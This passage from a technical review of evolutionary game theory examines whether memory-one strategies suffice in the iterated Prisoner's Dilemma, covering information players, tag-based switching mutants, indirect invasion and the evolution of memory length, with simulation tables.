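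The simulations also do not assume that one average score describes each pair of strategies. When players randomise, their scores vary from one 200-round match to the next. For one such pair, Knight and colleagues found that a formula based on average scores did not reproduce the simulated fixation probabilities.

Knight and colleagues acknowledge that the rankings depend on which 164 strategies were in the library, and they expect handshakes to become less reliable when players make mistakes. Mistakes would severely affect Collective Strategy, because with a 1% error rate, two of its players would get through only about 50 rounds, on average, before one defected by accident and ended their cooperation for good.

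The early defection that makes handshakers hard to replace also makes them slower to spread. Knight and colleagues suggest that a player who knew how common its own type was could avoid this trade-off by playing like a good invader while rare and switching to a handshake once it became common. A handshake cannot supply that knowledge, because it gives a player information only about the current opponent.

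## Mutants that use information from all their opponents

A player that keeps a record of every opponent can count how many share its strategy. Lee and colleagues designed a strategy that changes its play as that number grows.

### Why the best play depends on how common a strategy is

If j of the N players are mutants, each mutant meets N − j residents and each resident meets j mutants. Matches between the two types therefore affect the mutants' lead through

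(N − j) × s_XY − j × s_YX.

While mutants are rare, the first term matters most, so they should earn as much as they can from residents. Once they are common, the second term matters most, and they can benefit from holding down the residents' payoff even if this lowers their own somewhat. Lee and colleagues point out that the mutants' share changes, giving them something to respond to, in any population larger than two.

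Take tit-for-tat residents who make no mistakes. Each time a mutant cooperates with one of them, the mutant pays 1 and gets 3 back in the next round, a net gain of 2. The resident receives 3 and pays 1 to return the favour, so it also gains 2. Mutants should therefore cooperate with residents while they make up less than half the population, and defect against them afterwards. With 5% errors, tit-for-tat returns favours less reliably and the switch should come at about 45%:

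| Mutants' share of a large population | Lead if they cooperate with residents | Lead if they defect against residents |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 0% | 0.77 | −0.77 |
| 25% | 0.56 | −0.11 |
| 50% | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| 75% | 0.16 | 1.19 |
| Almost 100% | −0.05 | 1.85 |

Mutants cooperate with one another in both columns, so the first column shows ALLC and the second shows the conditional defector of Adami and Hintze. When a mutant switches to defecting against residents, its payoff per match falls from about 1.8 to 0.2, but the resident's falls further, from 1.9 to 0.1. The switch therefore becomes advantageous slightly before mutants make up half the population.

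A memory-one mutant cannot make this switch, because the last round against a tit-for-tat player looks the same whether the mutant has 5 copies in the population or 95.

### How the information player works

Lee and colleagues call their strategy an information player. It uses its first ten rounds with each new opponent to gather data on all four of the opponent's cooperation probabilities. In each of these rounds, it chooses the move that is more likely to produce an outcome it has rarely seen with that opponent. If an outcome has occurred n times and the opponent cooperated after m of them, it estimates the probability of cooperation after that outcome as (m + 1)/(n + 2). For example, two cooperations out of three give an estimate of 3/5.

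The player assumes that all the opponents it has confidently classified as residents use the same strategy, so it pools its records of them. A single information player among 99 residents can collect nearly 900 responses in ten rounds.

Probing also helps information players recognize each other. When both moves would be equally informative, a fixed calculation on the history of the match decides between them. Another information player knows the same history, so each can predict what the other should do. Without errors, the first move that doesn't match the prediction identifies a resident, usually within three rounds. With errors, the player has to weigh the mismatches, and at a 5% error rate it takes four in ten rounds to classify an opponent confidently as a resident. Generous ZD players were the hardest to detect. After ten rounds, the method could identify 98% of them while misclassifying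 10% of information players.

After the probing phase, the player keeps updating the probability that each opponent is an information player. The sum of these probabilities, plus one for itself, is its estimate of j. It cooperates with opponents it judges to be information players. For everyone else, it searches for the memory-one strategy that maximises (N − j) × s_XY − j × s_YX, calculating the scores with Press and Dyson's determinant formula. Residents therefore face an ordinary memory-one strategy at any given moment, but the information player replaces it as its estimates change.

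Information players do not communicate, and newborn ones inherit no records. Lee and colleagues stress in a 2014 preprint that these players also do not observe matches between other players. However, every player has an identifying number, and everyone learns when a new player takes over a number.

### The simulated invasions

Each simulation began with one mutant among 99 residents. In every generation, each pair played one round, with a 5% chance of flipping each move. One player could then change strategy under the copying rule with σ = 1. Lee and colleagues ran at least 10,000 simulations for each pair of strategies. The table gives the takeover rate of each mutant (row) against each resident (column) as a multiple of the neutral rate, 1/100.

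| Mutant | Information player | ALLC | ALLD | TFT | WSLS | Generous ZD | Extortionate ZD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information player | – | 58.1 | 5.5 | 43.6 | 1.96 | 16.3 | 51.0 |
| ALLC | 0 | – | 0 | 49.5 | 0 | 21.1 | 54.8 |
| ALLD | 0 | 59.4 | – | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| TFT | 0 | 0 | 3.7 | – | 0 | 0 | 9.7 |
| WSLS | 0 | 34.7 | 0 | 7.1 | – | 0.32 | 21.2 |
| Generous ZD | 0 | 0 | 0.86 | 24.1 | 0 | – | 27.6 |
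| Extortionate ZD | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

The information player did better than a neutral mutant against every resident. None of the six memory-one strategies ever replaced it, although a neutral mutant would have replaced it about 100 times in 10,000 runs.

The preprint describes a player's payoff as the total over all opponents, while the published paper describes it as the average. Both contain the same table, and its numbers fit averages. An ALLD mutant among ALLC players has an average lead of 0.93 at every stage, which gives a takeover probability of 0.60 when σ is 1, close to the 0.59 in the simulations. With totals, ALLD would have taken over almost every time.

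### Which of these results need more than memory one

The table shows that the information player is a versatile mutant. Showing that memory-one mutants are not enough to test robustness would require a resident that resists all of them but not the information player. In four of the six columns with memory-one residents, a simple memory-one mutant did better than the information player, and in a fifth, ALLD, tit-for-tat also beat the neutral rate. Testing with memory-one mutants alone would therefore have shown that none of these five residents is evolutionarily robust.

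The generous ZD column matters most for Stewart and Plotkin's result. ALLC invades the generous ZD resident at 21 times the neutral rate, compared with 16 times for the information player, even though ALLC uses no memory. It succeeds because the errors reduce the residents' payoff with one another to 1.47.

There is also some doubt about which generous resident this was. Lee and colleagues list it as χ = 1/2, just below the threshold of 101/199 for a population of 100. But their results fit χ = 3/4 much better. In their ZD formulas, Stewart and Plotkin write the opponent's move first. Anyone who reads those formulas with the player's own move first turns the intended strategy, (1, 0.75, 0.35, 0.1), into (1, 0.35, 0.75, 0.1), for which χ is 3/4. The extortionate strategy changes in the same way. The fixation formula gives very different takeover rates for the two readings:

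| Mutant and resident | Simulated | Calculated, χ = 1/2 | Calculated, χ = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC among generous ZD players | 21.1 | 7.5 | 22.3 |
| Generous ZD among ALLD players | 0.86 | 0.003 | 0.92 |
| Extortionate ZD among ALLD players | 1.61 | 0.21 | 1.68 |

A mix-up of this kind seems the most likely explanation. If so, the generous resident was safely above the threshold and, in the absence of errors, would have been robust against any mutant that treats each match separately.

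The WSLS column does support Lee and colleagues' claim. Of the five memory-one mutants they tested against WSLS, four never took over and the fifth, ALLD, took over at a twentieth of the neutral rate. The information player took over at 1.96 times the neutral rate. Five mutants are a small sample of the memory-one strategies, so these results don't prove the claim.

Better information would have helped even more against WSLS. Suppose that mutants recognise one another by a tag, always cooperate among themselves, and play WSLS against residents until there are 12 mutants, after which they defect against residents. At a 5% error rate, they earn 1.9 with one another while residents earn 1.73, so they have a small advantage as soon as there are two of them. Their takeover probability is 5.6 times that of a neutral mutant. The real information player does worse because it has to probe its opponents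 to identify them, and it loses some cooperation by doing so.

When Lee and colleagues reduced the error rate to 1%, the information player's rate against tit-for-tat fell from 44 to 8 times neutral. Tit-for-tat players do badly with one another only after an error starts a cycle of retaliation, and when errors are rare, many pairs cooperate for a long time before that happens.

### A mutant that cooperates first and defects later

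The effect of knowing one's share of the population is easier to isolate in a game without errors than in these simulations, which include them. Suppose the resident in a population of 100 is the generous ZD strategy with χ = 0.6 from the earlier examples. It is robust against every mutant, of any memory length, that treats each match separately.

The mutants carry a tag that residents ignore. They always cooperate with one another. They also cooperate with residents at first, so everyone earns 2 and the mutants are neutral. If they switch to defecting against residents, each resident loses L = 2.22 per match with a mutant, and each mutant loses 0.6 × L per match with a resident. The mutants' lead becomes

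d_j = L × [j − 0.6 × (100 − j)] / 99.

This is positive when j is greater than 37.5, so mutants that switch when there are 38 of them are never behind the residents, and they are ahead from then on.

That is enough for selection of any strength to favour them. In the fixation formula, ρ is 1 divided by a sum of N terms (1, γ_1, γ_1γ_2 and so on), where γ_j = exp(−σd_j). The formula still holds when players' behaviour depends on j, because its derivation only requires that the number of mutants change by one at a time and that γ_j depend only on j. If no d_j is negative, every γ_j is at most 1, and so is every product. If some d_j is also positive, at least one product is below 1, so the N terms add up to less than N and ρ is greater than 1/N.

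In this example, the first 38 terms of the denominator equal 1. Under very strong selection the others vanish, so ρ is 1/38. This is the chance that a neutral mutant drifts to 38 copies, after which selection carries it to fixation. The table compares the switching mutant with a tagged mutant that defects against residents from the start, with rates again given as multiples of the neutral rate.

| Strength of selection | Defects against residents from the start | Switches at 38 |
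|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.01 | 0.92 | 1.14 |
| σ = 0.1 | 0.21 | 1.71 |
| σ = 1 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.27 |
| σ = 1, with total payoffs | practically 0 | 2.62 |

Lee and colleagues tested a similar mutant, ConSwitch, an information player that uses tags instead of probing. Without errors, it replaced their generous ZD resident at about 1.6 times the neutral rate in one set of simulations and at twice that rate in another, where it took over in 20 of 1,000 runs. A neutral mutant would take over in 20 or more runs only about once in 300 such experiments. The calculation gives 2.0 times the neutral rate for a resident with χ = 3/4 and 2.5 times for one with χ = 1/2, which agrees reasonably well with the simulations.

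The information player without tags did less well against generous ZD residents when there were no errors. It beat the neutral rate only when χ, in Lee and colleagues' notation, was at least 0.8. They attribute the shortfall to the payoff lost by probing.

### No resident that treats each match separately is safe

The argument does not depend on the resident being a generous ZD strategy, or even on its having a short memory. Consider any resident that responds only to the moves within each match, in a population of at least three. Let tagged mutants cooperate with one another and treat residents exactly as residents treat each other. Their lead is then

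(j − 1) × (2 − s_YY) / (N − 1),

which is never negative, because no pair can average more than 2 each. If residents earn less than 2 with one another, the mutants are ahead as soon as there are two of them, as in Robson's secret handshake.

If residents do earn 2 with one another, the mutants stay neutral until they make up more than half the population and then defect against residents. A resident gets no benefit from a defector, so it earns at most 0 in each match with a mutant, and the mutant earns at least 0. The mutants' lead is then at least 2 × (2j − N)/(N − 1), which is positive, so selection favours the mutants in this case too.

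This proof ignores errors and assumes that matches restart whenever the population changes. The second assumption matters for unforgiving residents such as grim. If the mutants switched to defection and their number then fell back below half, grim players who remembered the defections would keep punishing them, and the mutants would no longer be neutral.

The answer to question (d) is therefore no. The robustness results do not hold when mutants can use information from outside the match, even if the resident has a longer memory of each match.

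A resident might still protect itself by using such information too. Lee and colleagues conjecture that in sufficiently large populations their information player resists all memory-one mutants. They did not try to optimise it against mutants with longer memories, and they acknowledge that a mutant could imitate the probing moves and be mistaken for an information player.

### The premise behind the disagreement

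Stewart and Plotkin assume that each pair of strategies has one fixed pair of scores. The switching mutant breaks this assumption, because against a resident with χ = 0.6 it earns 2 while it is rare and 0.67 once it is common. Their criterion gives the wrong answer with either score. The mutant appears to be neutral if the score is 2 and selected against if it is 0.67.

The information player also departs from the premise because even two information players have no single long-run score with each other, since each has met different opponents and drawn slightly different conclusions about them. Lee and colleagues therefore measured takeover rates by simulation instead of using the fixation formula.

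For weak selection, no errors, long-run payoffs and no use of history, they write that Stewart and Plotkin's results "are not contradicted by our empirical results". This is compatible with their own broader claim that memory-one players are not generally sufficient, because that claim applies when players use history.

Of the four conditions in the concession, only the one about history is needed to exclude the switching mutant. Selection favours that mutant even when selection is weak (σ = 0.01), the players make no errors, and the calculation uses long-run payoffs.

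Lee and colleagues suggest that memory-one strategies would suffice if no player could track its past outcomes against another player. This condition is stricter than necessary for the generous residents above the threshold. Without errors, these residents resist mutants that remember an entire match, provided that nothing a mutant learns outside the match affects how it plays in it. A mutant that can count visible tags, meanwhile, can know its share of the population without any memory. The phrase "beyond memory-one" in their paper's title is therefore a slightly misleading description of what gives the mutant its advantage.

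Glynatsi and Knight separated the two kinds of information in a different setting. They calculated the memory-one strategy that would earn the most for each possible number of copies in the population. They then compared two players, one who updated their strategy as the number of copies changed and one who kept the strategy that was best at the start. Both players used memory-one strategies throughout, so any difference came from knowing the composition of the population. Across 182 simulated contests that began with one to three copies, updating raised the probability of taking over by an average of 4.4%, and in some cases by 25%.

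These gains are much smaller than the switching mutant's. One likely reason is that Glynatsi and Knight's player maximises its own payoff, whereas the switching mutant gets ahead by sacrificing some of its payoff to reduce the residents' payoff.

### Longer memory against several kinds of opponent

A record of a single match can also help a player who must use one rule against different opponents. Glynatsi and Knight drew 152 random pairs of memory-one opponents. For each pair, they looked for the memory-one strategy and the version of Gambler that did best against both opponents, and compared the two. Gambler responds to both players' last moves and also remembers the opponent's first two moves. It has 17 probabilities to optimise, including one for its opening move.

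In matches of 500 rounds, Gambler never did worse than the memory-one strategy and often did better. It was almost guaranteed not to do worse, since a Gambler that ignores the opening moves is a memory-one strategy. It can do better because the opponent's first two moves are a clue to which of the two opponents the player is facing, even though they have no direct influence on what a memory-one opponent will do later.

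Fischer, Frid and colleagues (2013), in *Fusing enacted and expected mimicry generates a winning strategy*, proposed MaRS (mimicry and relative similarity), a strategy that responds to opponents according to their similarity to itself. It imitates its opponent, allows for the opponent imitating it in return, and uses two measures of similarity to decide when to apply each principle. In simulations with various strategies and learning algorithms, it outperformed every opponent and drove uncooperative ones towards extinction. *The effect of similarity perceptions on human cooperation and confrontation* presents MaRS as the repeated-game version of a broader theory, in which people's decisions to cooperate depend on how similar they think the other person is to them.

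Lee and colleagues wrote their own version of MaRS, which may differ from the original, and tested it in the same populations as the information player. Without errors, it replaced tit-for-tat at 59 times the neutral rate and their generous ZD resident at 1.5 times. It was about neutral against ALLC and WSLS. Selection favoured both this version of MaRS and generous tit-for-tat as newcomers against each other, with MaRS replacing generous tit-for-tat at twice the neutral rate and generous tit-for-tat replacing MaRS at six times.

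At a 5% error rate, the MaRS version became much more vulnerable. Tit-for-tat replaced it at three times the neutral rate, and the generous ZD strategy replaced it at 18 times the neutral rate. The information player and MaRS could not invade each other at either error rate.

Lee and colleagues class MaRS as an information player because it keeps a record of each opponent, but they describe it as using that record to respond to the same opponent. If it does not combine records, Stewart and Plotkin's proof applies to it, and it should not beat the neutral rate against a generous resident above the threshold. The simulated rate of 1.5 need not contradict the proof, because the proof assumes infinitely long matches and the simulated matches ended whenever a player changed strategy.

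### Exploiting only the weak

Adami and Hintze had suggested that a strategy with a longer memory might extort some opponents and cooperate with others. In *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024) looked for this behaviour in a tournament of 204 strategies. They used the moves in each match to estimate how often a player cooperated after each of the four possible outcomes of a round, and measured how far these four numbers were from those of the nearest extortionate ZD strategy. This let them compare strategies of any memory length and see whether one strategy behaved differently towards different opponents.

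The highest-scoring strategies cooperated with one another but came close to extortion against many of the weaker strategies. Several of them had been trained automatically to score highly, and nobody had programmed them to treat opponents selectively. Strategies that tried to extort everyone won most of their matches but finished near the bottom. With payoffs of R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, the best strategy earned 2.94 per round, while three extortionate ZD strategies earned about 1.82, barely more than ALLD.

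In an earlier version of the study, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2019) wrote that no memory-one strategy can extort selectively. The abstract of the published version no longer includes that claim. A memory-one player uses the same four cooperation probabilities against every opponent, so it cannot be an extortionate ZD strategy in one match and something else in the next. But different opponents lead it into different outcomes, so its behaviour can look quite different from match to match. The measurement adds to this effect, because when a match never reached some outcome, Knight and colleagues used the player's overall cooperation rate in place of the missing probability.

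The fourth-best strategy in the tournament was a trained memory-one player, which scored 2.91 per round. Its distance from extortion varied between opponents even more than that of the winner, which responds to the last two rounds and the opponent's first two moves. Longer memory therefore added only about 1% to payoff at the top of this tournament.

A strategy can also resist invasion well but score poorly against a broad field. Collective Strategy, the best resister in the earlier simulations of Knight and colleagues, came 182nd of 204 here, and a simpler strategy called Handshake came last. Both defect against nearly every opponent they do not recognise. This greatly lowers their scores in a tournament where almost all opponents are strangers, but they rarely meet strangers in a population made up mostly of their own kind.

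## From resisting invasion to what evolves

Selection never favours a mutant replacing a robust resident, but a neutral mutant can still replace it by chance, and that mutant need not be robust. A list of robust strategies therefore does not determine how long a population spends at each one or how much its members cooperate.

### How a robust resident disappears

ALLD cannot invade a population of tit-for-tat players who open with cooperation and make no mistakes, because it earns nothing after the first round. But ALLC is a neutral mutant that can spread by chance, and defectors can exploit it. If ALLC makes up a fraction z of a large population, a lone ALLD player averages 3z while everyone else gets 2, so ALLD can invade once z exceeds 2/3. The generous resident with χ = 0.6 is vulnerable in the same way. ALLD earns 0.67 from each of those residents, so it can invade once ALLC reaches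 4/7 (57%) of the population.

*Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) gives two reasons why ALLC may do better than a neutral mutant. Tit-for-tat players must spend effort interpreting the opponent's last move, and their retaliation hurts them when a player makes a move by mistake.

For rare mutations in a population of 100 with σ = 1, the fixation formula gives these probabilities:

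| Resident | Mutant | Probability that the mutant takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | ALLD | practically 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | ALLC | 0.01 |
| ALLC | ALLD | 0.64 |
| ALLD | Tit-for-tat | 0.10 |

Suppose each mutant is equally likely to play either of the two strategies that the residents don't play. A tit-for-tat population then survives about 200 mutants on average, an ALLC population about three, and an ALLD population about 20. In the long run the population spends roughly 90% of its time playing tit-for-tat, 1% playing ALLC and 9% playing ALLD, even though ALLD almost never replaces tit-for-tat directly.

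### No strategy blocks every indirect route

*No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Boyd and Lorberbaum, 1987) proves that every deterministic strategy has a weakness of this kind if matches are long enough. When a deterministic strategy plays itself, some histories never occur. A neutral mutant can differ from the resident after one of those histories, and a third strategy can then produce that history and reward the mutant for responding differently.

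For tit-for-tat, the neutral mutant can be tit-for-two-tats and the third strategy can be suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects first and then copies its opponent. Tit-for-tat and suspicious tit-for-tat take turns defecting forever and average 1 each. Tit-for-two-tats doesn't retaliate against the opening defection, so it and suspicious tit-for-tat cooperate from round two on and average 2. As long as a few players use suspicious tit-for-tat, tit-for-two-tats does better than tit-for-tat.

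Mistakes can remove this weakness because they make every sequence of moves possible. According to *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, a deterministic strategy can then be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every sequence. ALLD meets this condition, and so does WSLS when B = 3, C = 1 and errors are rare. Mistakes don't protect generous strategies in this way, since errors can give ALLC an advantage over them.

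For games without mistakes, García and van Veelen (2016) proved a stronger result in *In and out of equilibrium I*. If the match is likely enough to continue after each round, every equilibrium has a neutral mutant that can drift into the population and give a second mutant a selective advantage. They call this an indirect invasion. Populations can leave both cooperation and defection this way.

García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, illustrate both directions with matches that continue with probability 0.75 after each round and so last four rounds on average. Their payoffs are each 1 higher than the ones used here, so the payoff differences are the same. ALLD can invade a mixture of tit-for-tat and ALLC once ALLC makes up 56% of it. In a population of ALLD, suspicious tit-for-tat is a neutral mutant because it never cooperates first. A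 second mutant cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its opponent. On average, it loses 0.44 per round against ALLD but earns 1.25 per round against suspicious tit-for-tat, because the two cooperate from round two on. It can therefore invade once suspicious tit-for-tat makes up 26% of the population.

García and van Veelen also simulated populations of 512 and 1,024 players, starting with ALLD. Each player was a finite-state machine, and a mutation could add a state, delete one, or change a move or a transition. The machines could grow without limit, so their memory was not capped. With a mutation probability of 0.0001 per player, a new mutant appeared about every 10 to 20 generations. The populations kept swinging between cooperation and defection. García and van Veelen conclude that the players' cognitive ability may have little effect on these cycles, and that how mutation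 explores the possible strategies matters more for the level of cooperation.

### A larger space has more stepping stones

Longer memory adds neutral mutants and ways to exploit them. Consider deterministic strategies that respond only to the opponent's last n moves and never defect first. They all cooperate fully with one another, so any of them can replace any other by drift. Glynatsi and colleagues' conditions for a partner show which of them an opponent can exploit, meaning that some opponent earns more than 2 per round against them. With B = 3 and C = 1, the counts are:

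| Moves remembered (n) | Strategies that never defect first | Exploitable | Share exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 63% |
| 3 | 128 | 89 | 70% |

With n = 1, the only exploitable strategy is ALLC. With n = 2, tit-for-two-tats can also be exploited, by an opponent that alternates between cooperating and defecting. That opponent would average a payoff of only 1 against tit-for-tat.

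The number of strategies that no mutant can exploit also rises, from 1 to 3 to 39, so a cooperative population has more safe strategies to drift to. Whether it cooperates for longer depends on the balance between the two kinds of strategy and on how quickly mutants that can exploit a stepping stone appear.

### Counting robust strategies with longer memories

Stewart and Plotkin studied this balance in their 2016 work on group size and memory. They estimated the probability that a randomly drawn cooperative strategy resists every mutant that does not sustain cooperation, and the corresponding probability for defecting strategies. They call these probabilities the volumes of robust strategies. Because populations leave robust strategies by indirect invasion, Stewart and Plotkin expect the relative volumes to determine the share of time a population spends in cooperation versus defection.

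To calculate with longer memories, they use the shadow players mentioned earlier, who repeat moves from previous rounds. Each real player gets m − 1 shadows, so a game between n players with m rounds of memory becomes a game with n × m players who remember one round. If m is 3 and a player's first five moves are D, C, C, D, C, the shadows play as follows:

| Round | Real player | First shadow | Second shadow |
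|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | C | C | D |
| 4 | D | C | C |
| 5 | C | D | C |

Each row contains the real player's last three moves. Press and Dyson's determinant method also works in the larger game and gives an equation linking the players' long-run scores.

The mapping does not simplify the long-memory strategies. A two-player strategy with m rounds of memory still has 4^m probabilities, and its memory-one equivalent belongs to a game with 2m players. A survey of memory-one strategies in the original two-player game would not include the long-memory strategy.

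Stewart and Plotkin reduce the number of probabilities by considering only players who count how often each side cooperated in the last m rounds. That leaves (m + 1)² probabilities in a two-player game, or 121 instead of about a million when m is 10. The restriction excludes some well-known strategies. For example, AON_2, the all-or-none strategy with two rounds of memory, has to distinguish mutual cooperation followed by mutual defection from two rounds in which the players took turns cooperating. A player who only counts can't distinguish these, because each side cooperated once in both cases.

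In two-player games, robust cooperators make up a growing share of all robust strategies as memory increases. Stewart and Plotkin attribute this to more effective punishment. A rough calculation shows why punishment strengthens with memory length m. A randomly drawn cooperative strategy always cooperates after a perfect record, but after any other record its probability of cooperating averages 1/2. A single defection stays on the record for m rounds, so it provokes about m/2 defections in that time. Longer memory also weakens defecting residents. They always defect after a record of pure defection but respond at random to anything else, so a mutant who cooperates once gets about m/2 cooperative moves in return.

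The absolute volumes of both kinds fall as memory grows, because a strategy with more probabilities has more ways to fail. Stewart and Plotkin write that players with longer memories have access to a greater volume of robust cooperative strategies, but their supplement shows that only the relative volume increases. A randomly drawn cooperative strategy is less likely to be robust when it has a longer memory.

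They checked the volumes by drawing a million strategies and testing each against 100,000 random mutants in matches of 2,000 rounds. A mutant could exploit one of the three-round residents described earlier only by repeatedly cooperating once and defecting twice, and random mutants rarely follow such an exact pattern. This check could therefore count some vulnerable residents as robust.

### When memory itself evolves

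Stewart and Plotkin then let mutations change memory length as well as strategy. Their populations had ten players, all starting with one round of memory. Once strategies had evolved to an equilibrium, mutations could also lengthen or shorten memory by one round.

In the public goods game, each contribution cost C = 1 and produced a benefit of B = 1.2, which the group divided equally, including the contributor. In a group of two, contributing therefore has a net cost of 0.4 and gives the other player 0.6. This is a donation game with a benefit-to-cost ratio of 1.5, which is too low for WSLS to resist invasion and just high enough for AON_2 to resist it when there are no errors.

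| | Two-player games | All ten players together |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | rises well above one round | reaches only two rounds in 50,000 generations |
| Cooperation | cooperators replace defectors | defectors remain dominant |
| Average payoff | rises five- to tenfold | rises much less |

In two-player games, residents can punish a mutant and still cooperate with one another. But when the whole population forms one group, a resident who punishes a mutant by withholding contributions reduces the other residents' shares as much as the mutant's.

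Memory increases even though a robust resident resists mutants of every memory length. Stewart and Plotkin's explanation is that neutral drift keeps producing residents that are not robust, and mutants with longer memories are better at replacing them. To test this, they drew a million residents for each memory length from one to ten rounds, and tried 100,000 mutants with one more round of memory and 100,000 with one fewer against each. In two-player games, the mutants with longer memory took over more often on average at every length.

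The test supports their explanation, but they drew the residents at random, whereas an evolving population encounters the particular non-robust strategies that arise from robust ones by drift. The simulations also started at the minimum memory length, so memory could only rise at first, and some increase would have occurred without selection. But the ten-player games started there too, and memory hardly rose in them, so the starting point alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

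These simulations also imposed no penalty for longer memory. When each remembered round reduced the payoff by 0.1, much shorter memories evolved and cooperation increased less. That penalty is large, since mutual cooperation yields only 0.2 per round.

Li, Deb Nath and Al-amin (2026), in *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, also report that longer memory succeeds. They simulated 100 players with a 2% error rate and frequent mutation, and strategies with two rounds of memory ended up with 61% of the population. They also tested three of these strategies as invaders, and all three always replaced ALLD. They describe this as ten times the neutral rate, which implies that the invaders started with about a tenth of the population. The invasions are weak evidence that the second round of memory helps, because tit-for-tat also replaces ALLD easily under such conditions.

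### Players who learn in a smaller space

Schmid and colleagues separated two timescales and reached a result less favourable to memory. In their learning simulations, each of the two players keeps to a fixed strategy space for a billion steps. The average payoffs then determine which strategy space spreads.

With fairly strong selection, players with reactive strategies outscored memory-one players at all nine cost levels tested, from 0.1 to 0.9 of the benefit. Two memory-one players still earned more together than two reactive players. The table shows each player's average payoff when the benefit is 1:

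| Cost | Memory-one against memory-one | Reactive against memory-one | Memory-one against reactive | Reactive against reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.322 | 0.288 | 0.248 | 0.267 |
| 0.5 | 0.135 | 0.142 | 0.091 | 0.114 |

At a cost of 0.3, it is best to use the same kind of memory as the other player. Memory-one players can therefore persist once they are common, but they cannot spread from a few individuals. At a cost of 0.5, reactive strategies earn a higher payoff against either kind of opponent, although both players would be better off if both used memory one. The choice of memory length is then itself a Prisoner's Dilemma. Under weak selection, players who ignore the past do best.

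These results do not directly contradict Stewart and Plotkin's. Schmid and colleagues compare no memory, memory of the opponent's last move and memory of both last moves, while Stewart and Plotkin start with memory of both last moves and extend it. The drawback of more memory also differs. Schmid's players have a larger strategy space to search and spend time on poor strategies while searching it. In Stewart and Plotkin's simulations, a mutant arrives with a complete strategy, which the population keeps or loses.

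### The effect of memory under weak selection

Sun and colleagues compare whole classes of strategies with a single formula. They place players on a network, where each player interacts with and imitates only neighbours. Selection is very weak, new strategies are rare, and each new strategy is a random draw from the class. They say that cooperation emerges if players cooperate in more than half of all moves, which happens when the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeds

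(L × τ + 1) / (τ + L).

The number τ depends on the network and is the ratio a one-shot game would require. L depends on the class of strategies, and a smaller L makes cooperation easier as long as L is above 1. In infinitely long matches without errors, L is 5 for deterministic reactive strategies and 529/239, or about 2.2, for deterministic memory-one strategies. On a network where a one-shot game requires a ratio of 10, the required ratio falls to 3.4 for these reactive strategies and 1.9 for these memory-one strategies.

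In a large population where everyone meets everyone, no ratio B/C is high enough for cooperation in a one-shot game. The size of τ then grows without limit and the formula approaches L. At B/C = 3, players would therefore cooperate in more than half of their moves with memory-one strategies, but not with reactive ones. L falls further for strategies with two and three rounds of memory, so Sun and colleagues conclude in favour of longer memory.

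The advantage depends on accurate play. For deterministic reactive strategies, any error makes L infinite, so repetition no longer helps. For deterministic memory-one strategies, L becomes negative once errors are frequent enough, and repetition then hinders cooperation.

Because selection is weak in this model, the population spends nearly the same amount of time at every strategy, and cooperation stays close to 50%. The formula predicts whether it is slightly above or below 50%. Memory could raise cooperation above 50% and still leave it far below the levels that Stewart and Plotkin observed under strong selection.

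### Large populations with many mutants

Nowak finds that one round of memory can be enough for nearly full cooperation, even when cooperating requires a large sacrifice. His August 2026 study covers populations of 100 to 100,000 players. In each generation, every player picks a partner for an infinitely repeated game, then either copies someone or switches to a random strategy. Two-thirds of the probabilities in each new strategy are within 0.0001 of 0 or 1, and the rest are drawn uniformly.

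In a donation game where the cost is 95% of the benefit, memory-one populations of 1,000 players cooperated more than 90% of the time at mutation rates from 0.0003 to 0.04. With two rounds of memory and a similar cost, the median payoff was 54% of the maximum in populations of 100, 97% in populations of 1,000 and 99% in populations of 10,000. When the cost was 99% of the benefit, memory-one populations of fewer than about 2,500 players failed to cooperate, but populations of 100,000 reached 91% of the maximum payoff.

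Periods of cooperation still end in these simulations when reciprocating players drift towards ALLC and become too lenient. In large populations, though, frequent mutation maintains a mixture of strategies that slows this drift. Periods of cooperation among 1,000 players lasted up to about 50,000 generations, 2.5 times as long as when mutations were very rare. Among 100 players, more frequent mutation only shortened these periods. Frequent mutation also helps populations escape from defection, because strategies like tit-for-tat appear more often. Periods of defection lasted around 100,000 generations when mutations were rare but only a few hundred at a mutation rate of 0.005.

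García and van Veelen proved that no strategy is permanently safe from invasion, but their proof does not show how long a population takes to abandon a given strategy. Their populations had about 1,000 members, like Nowak's, and a mutation rate of 0.0001. In Nowak's simulations too, a population of 1,000 spent more time defecting than cooperating when the mutation rate was below 0.0001.

Stewart and Plotkin found gains from longer memory in populations of ten players, where mutations were rare and drawn uniformly. Nowak's memory-one players did well without longer memory, even at a much lower benefit-to-cost ratio, but his populations were larger, with more mutation and a bias towards extreme probabilities. When he removed the bias, many games stayed below the maximum payoff.

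He also tried the opposite extreme, allowing only probabilities close to 0 or 1, which leaves 16 memory-one strategies and 65,536 two-round strategies. In every Prisoner's Dilemma he studied, the two-round populations then reached the maximum payoff and the memory-one populations did not. In the donation games among these, the benefit is at most twice the cost, which is too low for WSLS. A memory-one player can use intermediate probabilities to forgive some defections and punish others, but without those probabilities it needs a second round of memory to adjust the punishment.

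Memory-one strategies also fell short in many Snowdrift games, where cooperating with a defector gives a higher payoff than defecting too. Taking turns is often the best outcome in these games. Memory-one populations tended to settle on versions of strategies that keep one player cooperating and the other defecting for long periods, and these versions earned less than the maximum payoff. Populations with two rounds of memory reached the maximum.

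### Which strategies can arise

Nowak doubts that evolution would find the best strategies with longer memories. To sustain cooperation at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 1.2, an all-or-none strategy needs five rounds of memory. A deterministic five-round strategy specifies a move for each of 1,024 histories, so the chance of drawing this one at random is about 1 in 10^308. Even with three rounds of memory, there are too many strategies to search systematically.

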